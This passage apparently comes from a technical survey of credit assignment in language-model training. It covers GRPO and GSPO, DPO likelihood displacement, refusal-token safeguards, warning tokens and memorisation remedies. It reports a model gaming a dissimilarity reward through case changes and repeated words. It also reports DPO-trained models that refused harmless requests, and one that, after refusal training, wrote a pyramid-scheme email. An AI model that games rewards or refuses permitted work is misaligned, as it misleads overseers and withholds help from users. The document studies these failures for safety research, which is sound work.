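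They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When they updated the model once per batch and left out the correction for the mismatch between the programs, training soon collapsed. With two or more updates per batch, training stayed stable only if they both clipped the ratios and made the model reuse its earlier choice of subnetworks. All the experiments used mathematics problems, but the argument doesn't depend on what the reward measures.

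PPO's clipping limits the error imperfectly because it depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token that falls from a probability of 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so a clipping limit of 0.2 allows the change, although it moves 19 per cent of the probability to other tokens. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and hits the limit, although hardly any probability has moved. A safe answer that the model almost never gives can therefore be slow to become common, even when it receives a high reward. Qi and colleagues instead limit the amount of probability that moves, which made training more stable than it was with GRPO.

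Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which the Qwen team introduced earlier in 2025, corrects the answer as a whole. It uses the ratio

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T},$$

where the root keeps the ratios of long answers within a manageable range. In the earlier case of 500 tokens that each became 2 per cent more probable, $s$ is only 1.02. GRPO can clip one token of an answer and continue to train on the next, whereas GSPO clips the entire answer or none of it.

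GSPO is no better than GRPO at locating a harm, because both give every token of an answer the same advantage. The "sequence" in GSPO's name refers to its correction for outdated samples. In their December paper, Zheng and colleagues returned to clipping individual tokens, which had "worked decently", and left clipping whole responses for later work.

### Agents whose steps look harmless

An agent, a model that uses tools over many turns, produces much longer outputs. Zhang cites a set-up for software tasks in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder and, twenty turns later, makes the folder public so that a colleague can open a presentation. Both steps are routine, but together they leak the list. With one reward for the whole task, GRPO would penalise every turn equally.

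Whether a step deserves blame depends on what the agent could know. Making the folder public was a bad decision if the agent could see the list in it, but reasonable if the list was hidden. Zhang notes that most current methods ignore this distinction and judge steps only by how the task turned out.

Trying alternatives is also harder with agents than with ordinary text. To use VinePPO here, developers would have to restore the folder, its permissions and everything else the agent had changed, and let it continue several times. They can't take back an email the agent has already sent. Some methods instead use a language model to estimate what would have happened after a different step, but Zhang warns that these estimates are only predictions unless someone checks them against real repetitions.

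Records of past tasks may not even show whether a step helps or harms. Zhang proves this with a hidden condition that determines what the agent does. Suppose an agent deletes a backup in half of its tasks and never loses data. Deletion might always be safe, or it might have been safe only because another program made a second copy in exactly those tasks. A log that doesn't mention the second copy would look the same in both cases.

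Several methods give credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions that the agent took from the same state in different attempts, so that differences in outcome depend less on what came before. *CARL* (2025) rewards only the actions at decisive points, which it identifies by how uncertain the model was about what to do. According to Zhang, it matched full training with 72 per cent fewer updates on the tasks tested. Uncertainty could be a poor guide for safety, because an agent that routinely makes folders public is not uncertain about doing so, and CARL might therefore skip the step that caused the leak.

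Two works from 2026 apply reinforcement learning directly to harms that develop over several steps, and both train a separate monitor. *StepSafe* (2026) teaches a monitor when to let an agent continue, when to ask for clarification and when to stop it. It argues that GRPO's shared advantage gives too little information about these individual decisions, since an intervention may prevent harm or needlessly interrupt a safe task.

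*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a monitor for conversations between a user and an assistant. The monitor tries several actions from the same point in a conversation, and the assistant continues after each one. A classifier then scores each finished conversation for harm, and the reward also depends on how often the monitor intervened. Comparing actions from the same point makes the credit more specific, and scoring the whole conversation can still capture a harm that no single message contains. However, the credit goes to the monitor's interventions, so the training doesn't teach the assistant which of its replies made the harm possible.

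## Preference training for refusals that made models refuse less

Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the probability gap between a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. The person or model that chooses between them reads both in full, so a harm that lies in a combination of words can count against a response. But the update acts through tokens and internal representations that the two responses share. In one set of experiments, researchers tried to use DPO to make two models refuse dangerous requests more often, but both refused less often.

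### How DPO turns a comparison into an update

When a model is trained on a reward with a KL penalty, as in the worked example, the best solution gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. DPO solves this relation for the reward. If the trained model $p_\theta$ is the best solution for some reward, that reward must be $\beta\log(p_\theta/\pi_0)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

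DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which people prefer response $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The constant cancels in the difference. Maximum likelihood training on the recorded choices then gives the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}.$$

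Training therefore needs no separate reward model. Each update follows

$$-\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big).$$

If both responses open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel out because they are equal and opposite in the same context. From the first difference on, training pushes every token of the preferred response up and every token of the rejected response down, all with the same weight. This weight shrinks as the gap $m$ grows.

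The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less probable. Suppose the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.6 to 0.3 and the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.03. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 10, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The total probability of all other responses rises from 0.1 to 0.67, and the loss does not constrain what those responses contain.

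In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability shifts to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model would make a certain statement. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on such prompts, they applied DPO for 100 steps. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of answers.

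| Model and pair (Razin and colleagues) | Largest fall of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
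| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

Much of the displacement was harmless, such as a shift from "Yes" to "yes". The worst shifts occurred when the two words in the pair had similar meanings.

In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply but briefly. By the fifth step it had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs that trained stably. By step 25 the biggest gainer was "no" with a space in front of it, and at step 100 forms of "no" still dominated. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-2B, where "yes" was among the top three gainers in only two of ten runs and "Yeah" in one. Without the preliminary fine-tuning, OLMo-1B no longer moved towards "Yes", but Gemma-2B moved towards it in seven of ten runs. Whether the opposite answer gains a lot of probability therefore depends on the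 model and on when training stops.

### Why the preferred word can lose probability

At each position, the network encodes the prompt and the text so far as a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. The output layer stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, which raises the logit of the preferred token $y^+$ relative to that of the rejected token $y^-$ and also changes the logit of every other token.

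Suppose each vector has two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how common it is in everyday answers. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2), and the table shows what happens when $h$ moves by a tenth of that difference.

| Word | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 60% | 54.1% |
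| "Never" | −0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| "Yes" | +0.4 | 30% | 40.4% |

"No" is almost ten times as probable as "Never", up from six times, so the loss has improved. But "Never" is the more negative word, so moving away from it made the whole context less negative. This cancelled the gain for "No" and made "Yes" more probable.

A real update also changes the word vectors, which raises "No" and lowers "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that if only these vectors could change, the preferred word would never lose probability. Displacement occurs when the movement of $h$ outweighs this effect. For all six word pairs they examined, most of the difference vector pointed in a direction unrelated to the preferred word. The imbalance was greatest for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, where the unrelated part had length 3.14 and the part along "No" had length 0.16.

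### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position. As in the earlier example of "ammonia" after "bleach" and after "soap", an update in one context spreads to another in proportion to the inner product of their embeddings. If the network represents the contexts in the rejected response much like those in the preferred response, penalties on the rejected response carry over to the preferred one.

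To measure this, Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $h^+_k$ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_k$ for the same in the rejected response,

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_{k} h^-_{k}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2.$$

The first term estimates how strongly the penalties carry over to the preferred response, and the second estimates how strongly the preferred response's own tokens reinforce each other. If the preferred response's sum is (3, 1) and the rejected response's is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected response's sum is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and displacement should be milder.

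The score simplifies the theory behind it. In the full formula, each inner product has a coefficient that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one, although only about 70 per cent of them were positive. The theory also describes the change at a single moment and assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely.

The simplified score still predicted changes in the preferred responses' probability accurately. Razin and colleagues ranked the response pairs in two general preference datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the preferred responses' probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one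 response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

### Refusals that trained models to comply

For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used 435 unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, 85 per cent of them for training. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. When one response refused and the other complied, the researchers labelled the refusal as preferred. Otherwise, a general reward model chose between them.

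After one pass of DPO through the training pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Before training, Llama declined twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training on that pair it wrote the email.

For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The preferred and rejected responses in these pairs mean almost the same thing, like "No" and "Never". Picking the preferred response at random made little difference, so the failure doesn't depend on bad choices by the reward model.

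The problem is worse when both responses in a pair open with the same words, because the training signal for those words cancels out. In one of Gemma's training pairs, both responses began "I cannot provide", so that pair did not directly make those words more or less likely. After training, the model answered the same request with a list of steps. Updates to later words or to other prompts must have indirectly removed the refusal.

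Training on pairs also contributed to the drop in refusals. DPO requires a preferred and a rejected response, so when both responses were good refusals, it penalised one of them. GRPO would get no training signal from such a pair if every refusal received the same reward. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of complying answers, as they had on the full data.

### Filtering the pairs and adding a likelihood term

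Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. One kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after dividing each sum of embeddings by the length of its response. Without this adjustment, the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one. Another remedy added a likelihood loss on the preferred response,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x),$$

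which directly opposes any fall in its probability. The third replaced the models' own responses with refusals and complying answers that came from a range of other models and that people had labelled.

| Training (Razin and colleagues) | Log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma | Log-probability of preferred responses, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
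| All pairs, with likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most clearly |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability, presumably to other refusals. Whether displacement does harm therefore depends on which responses gain the probability, and the training loss doesn't measure this.

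The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or both complied. The remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, so their labels carried information about the behaviour the researchers wanted. Only about 18 pairs remained, and the comparison did not include a random set of the same size. Less training alone could explain why refusals stopped falling, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, while keeping more caused refusals to fall again.

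Judging whole outputs correctly therefore does not ensure that training assigns credit correctly inside the network. Either refusal would have been an acceptable winner, and training widened the gap between them as intended. The model refused less because the penalty on one refusal also weakened others through shared representations. Comparing complete responses avoids having to label the harmful token, but it does not control how the resulting update affects other responses.

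### How often displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to train many models, and they do not claim that it usually fails in this way. *Suan* (2026) found nearly the opposite problem. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant for safety training, clearly lowered the probability of preferred responses, yet produced some of the most harmless models in the comparison. However, these models' output was lower in quality, and they refused more harmless requests. Evidently, the probability that preferred responses lose can also shift to overly cautious ones.

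Displacement is less likely to be benign in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a mathematics question are correct, so probability lost by a correct answer is more likely to go to a wrong one. The same survey of explanations finds broad support for the view that pairs of similar responses cause displacement, although researchers measure similarity in different ways.

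Later work has also changed the loss. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding a likelihood term seems to have largely kept preferred responses from becoming less likely, but the experiments did not include training without the term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance, chosen to make training less prone to pushing the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

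Better pairs do not always solve the problem. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to stop a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt contrasted good refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had written, the kind of pair that Razin and colleagues' filter favours. The paper's explanation is that DPO's gap compares two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates when it writes freely. A long refusal can become much more probable relative to a harmful answer while the model still starts most replies with "Sure".

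### Displacement when GRPO penalises wrong answers

Displacement can also occur in GRPO, which trains on newly sampled answers instead of fixed pairs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* measured how much GRPO's penalties on wrong answers limit the increase in correct answers' probability. For each mathematics question, the experimenters restored the original model, made one GRPO update on eight answers and measured the increase in the correct answers' probability. They then repeated the update without the penalties.

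In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, correct answers became less probable on a considerable share of the questions. In two other models, many gains were very small. Leaving out the penalties made the gains several times as large on many questions, though one of the models did better with the penalties on some questions.

The proposed remedy scores each token of a wrong answer by how much penalizing it is expected to lower the probability of correct answers, using inner products of hidden embeddings much as CHES does. It then reduces the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens. In one example, a wrong answer to a question about how many odd primes are below 30 missed the last one. Its highest-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that discusses the same problem, explains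 that the remedy does not weaken the updates on correct answers because doing so would also reinforce those answers less.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 41.1% |
| GRPO without penalties on wrong answers | 39.8% |
| GRPO with reduced penalties on selected tokens | 41.9% |

Over a full training run, the penalties did more good than harm. Most of the selective method's advantage in this table comes from solving one more problem out of 30 on one of the tests. The selective method also gained between 0.9 and 2.4 percentage points in four other comparisons with GRPO, and that pattern is more convincing than any single result.

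The effect can be much more serious when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. At first, rewards rose while the probability of correct responses stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120, that probability slowly declined while rewards kept rising. It then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

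They repeated the single-update test at different stages on the first 50 training questions, excluding those whose responses were all correct or all wrong. Between steps 120 and 140, one GRPO update made the correct responses less probable on more than half of the questions tested.

Deng and colleagues trace the decline partly to GRPO penalising good first steps in failed attempts. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalised these searches along with the later mistakes. Averaging over enough samples should correct these misplaced penalties, so the decline suggests that the groups were too small or that similar contexts interfered with each other. Deng and colleagues emphasise interference in their theory, and predict that it will be worst when the wrong responses are improbable and have representations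 similar to those of the correct ones.

The remedy adds a penalty only when a response's action, such as a search or an answer, has become less probable, and applies it only to the tokens responsible for the drop. Across seven question-answering tests, it improved average results relative to GRPO by 45.2 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO training tended to collapse, so much of the benefit probably comes from keeping training stable.

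None of these GRPO experiments trained refusals, but they suggest that sampling fresh outputs does not fully protect a real network from interference between good and bad outputs, even though it corrected many credit errors in the worked example.

### A few words that carry refusals

Refusals may be especially vulnerable to misplaced credit because they depend heavily on a few words. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the base model it came from. They gave both models the safety-trained model's replies to harmful requests and recorded the probability each assigned to every possible next token. The tokens whose probability safety training had raised most included "I", "'m", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant".

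To test whether these tokens influence behaviour, Wang and colleagues added 5 to the logits of the top 50 at every step of the base model's generation. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. When they boosted 50 random tokens by the same amount instead, the share was 35.0 per cent.

Several of these tokens typically open a refusal, as in "I'm sorry, but I cannot". However, Wang and colleagues averaged over all positions in a reply and boosted the tokens throughout, so their experiment is stronger evidence that certain words matter than that the opening matters. The Brazilian developers' experience is more direct evidence that the first token matters, though it comes from only one small model.

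Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task can lower its confidence in these words. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into training on school mathematics, the model's confidence in the 50 tokens fell along with its safety. Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original probabilities for selected safety tokens, while leaving other tokens largely free to change. The penalty is stronger for the tokens whose probabilities safety training had raised most.

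This penalty needs a correction when the training text is harmful. The original model supplies the target probabilities, but it too becomes less likely to refuse when given the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore also computes the original model's probabilities without the user's prompt and combines the two sets. In tests on four model families, with up to 10 per cent harmful training data, harmful requests succeeded in 5.75 to 9.27 per cent of cases on one benchmark and 13.5 to 29.5 per cent on another. Accuracy on the new tasks stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

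PACT protects refusals by applying its constraint token by token, even though people judge refusals from whole replies. This works because refusals, unlike dangerous advice about bleach and ammonia, use a small, stable vocabulary.

### A warning token at any point in an answer

If safety depends mainly on how a reply begins, a model that has started a harmful answer may be unlikely to stop. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a special warning token at any point in a harmful answer (*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*). They added the token by fine-tuning finished chat models, whereas *Safety Pretraining* puts similar tags into pretraining text.

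For each harmful answer $y$, the method picks a random position $i$ and inserts the warning token $w$ there. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\alpha_1\sum_{j=k}^{i}\log p_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<j})+\alpha_2 D_{\text{after}}+\alpha_3 D_{\text{benign}}.$$

The sum raises the warning token's probability at every position from a chosen starting point $k$ up to $i$. $D_{\text{after}}$ is a KL divergence that keeps the text after the warning close to what the original model would have written, and $D_{\text{benign}}$ does the same for answers to harmless requests. The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ balance the terms.

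The warning can be useful even if the model doesn't write it, because the company running the model can watch the token's probability and withhold an answer once that probability passes a threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 or 1 per cent, depending on the model. In tests on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, refusals and warnings together stopped nearly all the realistic attempts to obtain harmful answers, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The warning also worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although training had used only single exchanges.

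Xhonneux and colleagues compared putting the warning at random positions in the answer with always putting it at the start. The two versions did about equally well in most tests. But after the model had been fine-tuned on about 100 harmful examples and the researchers had reapplied the stored weight changes from warning training, the random-position version struck a much better balance between catching harmful answers and flagging harmless ones. This is some evidence for spreading the signal over the answer.

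The model learns to predict harm rather than identify where it begins, like the monitor that Li, Sheng and colleagues trained. It may also learn to react to the request alone. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that training the warning from the first token also made it more likely in refusals, and for two of the models they started slightly later in the answer.

All the harmful answers in the training data were replies to harmful requests, so the experiments don't show whether the model would warn about a dangerous mixture when answering an innocent question about cleaning. The method also leaves the harmful text about as probable as before, so it doesn't protect against someone who has full control of the model and can ignore the warning.

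## Reducing verbatim copying of training text

Refusals rely on a few typical words, but every word on a page copied from a novel is ordinary, and so is nearly every short phrase. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) examined stories written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It found that 99 per cent of their five-word sequences also occurred in the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code, but only 17 per cent of their eleven-word sequences did. Text counts as copied when it matches a source exactly over a long stretch, so a reader can't recognise copying from any single token.

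Copying is easier to score than dangerous advice, because a program that has the original can compare the two texts word by word. But the comparison doesn't show whether the user wanted the original text, such as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, or something new, such as a story about revolutionary Paris.

### Preferring a paraphrase to the original

ParaPO, short for paraphrase preference optimization, applies DPO to passages that a model can already reproduce. Chen and colleagues gave the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the real continuation. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely, and a larger Llama model paraphrased each one. DPO then treated the paraphrase as preferred and the original as rejected.

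To measure copying from web pages and books, they gave the model the opening of passages that were not in the training pairs and counted how often its continuation scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, so 0.5 means roughly half the words match. For creative writing, the score is the share of eleven-word sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. To measure copying that users want, they asked the model for the openings of public-domain books and poems and again counted close matches. All figures in the table are percentages.

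| Training of Llama 3.1 8B (Chen and colleagues) | Web copying | Book copying | Copying in creative writing | Recall of requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the test books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| NPO on the test books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Likelihood training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| DPO on random passages and their paraphrases | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
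| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Gradient ascent and NPO are unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen texts from a finished model. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) proposed gradient ascent for this purpose in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. It reverses the likelihood loss, so that training lowers the probability of every token in the text. NPO (negative preference optimization) uses only the rejected half of a DPO pair:

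$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big).$$

NPO initially penalises each token as strongly as gradient ascent does, but the penalty fades as the text becomes less probable than it was in the starting model. This makes training more stable. Both methods almost eliminated copying from the targeted books, but copying in creative writing hardly changed.

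### What the comparison with unlearning leaves open

These results don't show that comparing two texts works better than penalising one. The unlearning methods trained on the books used in the test, while ParaPO trained on web pages, which gave unlearning an advantage on books and a disadvantage everywhere else. The scoring unit can't explain the difference either, since all three methods train on fixed text and spread one penalty evenly over the tokens of an unwanted passage (apart from shared opening words in DPO).

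A fairer test would apply gradient ascent or NPO to the same 16,000 web passages. If that reduced copying in creative writing as much as ParaPO did, the paraphrases would be unnecessary.

In another control, likelihood training on the paraphrases had little effect, so the penalty on the originals seems to be essential. A further control used DPO on random passages, most of which the model had presumably not memorised. It achieved about three quarters of ParaPO's reduction in web copying and half of its reduction in copying in creative writing, but only a fifth of its reduction in book copying. Some of ParaPO's effect therefore probably comes from a general shift from the style of web text towards the style of the model that wrote the paraphrases.

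Chen and colleagues also measured how ParaPO changed the probabilities the model assigned to 10,000 web documents outside the training set. Most of these probabilities changed little, but many documents to which the original model had assigned high probability became less probable. The model may have learned a general tendency to avoid very predictable continuations, which would explain why training on web pages also reduced copying from books.

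It would also explain why the model started copying later, or copied shorter stretches, but still used familiar phrases. In speeches, the share of eleven-word sequences found in the Pile fell from 22.3 to 13.7 per cent, while the share of five-word sequences stayed near 98 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model departs from a memorised text only after reproducing a fairly long stretch of it.

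When the two texts in a pair are similar, as an original and its paraphrase are by design, DPO tends to lower the probability of the preferred text too. That matters less here than with refusals, because almost any other wording also avoids the copy. The model still lost some general ability. Its accuracy fell from 64.0 to 61.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 58.0 to 53.5 per cent on school mathematics problems. In a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, ParaPO cut copying in creative writing from 15.1 to 10.2 per cent, and the mathematics score rose slightly.

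### Keeping the quotations that users want

The largest side effect was that the models became worse at reproducing quotations on request. Llama's recall of requested quotations fell from 26.5 to 1.5 per cent, and Qwen's from 31.0 to 12.5 per cent. The training pairs contained no user requests, so they didn't distinguish a requested quotation from a paragraph copied into a supposedly new story. Famous opening lines are also extremely predictable text.

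Chen and colleagues therefore added the missing context as a label, either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a conversation. With "No", the paraphrase was still the preferred text, and with "Yes", they reversed the preference. This resembles the markers for good and bad sentences in conditional pretraining, except that neither label means that the text is bad. They tested the method on Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary preference pairs to protect the model's other abilities.

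| Tulu 3 8B (Chen and colleagues) | Web copying | Copying in creative writing | Recall of requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Original model, instructed not to copy | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO without labels | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| ParaPO with labels, set to "No" | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| ParaPO with labels, set to "Yes" | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

With the label set to "Yes", the model recalled quotations almost as well as before, so the training had not erased the memorised text. Setting the label to "No" cut web copying by more than half. An instruction alone reduced copying much less, and mostly suppressed the quotations that users wanted. Ordinary instruction tuning, which did not target copying, had already reduced it in creative writing from 17.3 per cent in the base model to 8.7 per cent.

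The "No" setting made the model less useful in general. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests general instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent under "Yes". The setting also applies to the whole reply, so neither option is right when a user asks for an original speech that quotes one sentence of Lincoln's exactly. A scorer given both the request and the reply could in principle reward the quotation and penalise other copying, but these pairs don't train the model to make that distinction.

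### Rewarding text that differs from the original

Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, scored complete outputs that the model had just written. The data were 15,000 passages from the Pile that are known to be easy to extract, with 1,500 held out for testing. The model read 50 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 50. A scorer compared this output with the real continuation and gave a higher reward the less similar they were. Kassem then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the model to increase that reward.

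The scorer was either BLEU, with a reward of 100 minus the score, or BERTScore, which compares meaning. Kassem preferred BERTScore because it gave the best balance between dissimilarity and fluency. The number of continuations with a BLEU score of at least 75 against the original fell from 1,036 to 321 in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and from 910 to 497 in one with 1.3 billion.

Perplexity in the larger model rose from 1.9 to 4.5. Some increase is unavoidable, because memorised text is unusually predictable and any replacement will be less so. Kassem also tried subtracting perplexity from the BLEU-based reward, with equal weights. In the larger model, perplexity was then higher than with BLEU alone (8.6 against 6.1). This may be partly because the two terms are on different scales, with dissimilarity running up to 100 and perplexity mostly below 10.

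The model used several shortcuts during training. It first wrote the same text in capitals or lower case, then changed single words and numbers, and eventually rephrased whole passages. With too much training, it produced question marks or repeated a single word. A metric that counts "BLEACH" and "bleach" as different words would reward the change of case, although any reader would still recognize the copy.

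Even the intended behaviour can introduce errors. In one of Kassem's examples, the model should replace a memorised home address with an invented one. This protects a private person, but similar substitutions would make a news report or a software licence inaccurate, and the passages included both kinds of text. Kassem did not test whether the model could still quote on request.

This method also assigns credit unevenly. Kassem discounted later rewards by 5 per cent per token, so a reward at the end of a 50-token continuation counts about 8 per cent as much at the first token as at the last. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) found that copying from copyrighted works mostly begins near the start of a continuation. The early token choices, which matter most for avoiding a copy, therefore receive the weakest signal from the final score.

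Strong memorisation is also hard to correct by sampling. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, it reproduces a 50-token passage verbatim 95 per cent of the time. With GRPO, two thirds of groups of eight samples would then contain only identical copies and provide no training signal. ParaPO avoids this problem by supplying the alternative text.

### Breaking up a copy by dropping tokens

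Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed pretraining itself and scored no outputs at all. Their "goldfish loss" is the ordinary likelihood loss with some tokens left out:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{goldfish}}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where $G_t$ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens kept. As in SLUNG, the model still reads the dropped tokens as context, but the goldfish loss takes no account of what a token says. It drops about one token in $k$, usually one in four.

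When the model later reproduces the passage, it has to predict each dropped token without having been trained to predict it there. Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a passage of 256 tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.999, it copies the whole passage 77 per cent of the time. If it gives one token in three a probability of 0.95 instead, it copies the passage about 1 per cent of the time. For 16 tokens the figures are 98 and 75 per cent, so long copies become rare but most short phrases are still copied.

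The goldfish loss can work without solving the credit assignment problem because changing almost any word breaks up an exact copy, and nearly any replacement will do. Developers can therefore choose which tokens to exclude from the loss without considering their content. By contrast, to make "Mix the bleach with the ammonia" safe, training has to replace a particular word with a safe one.

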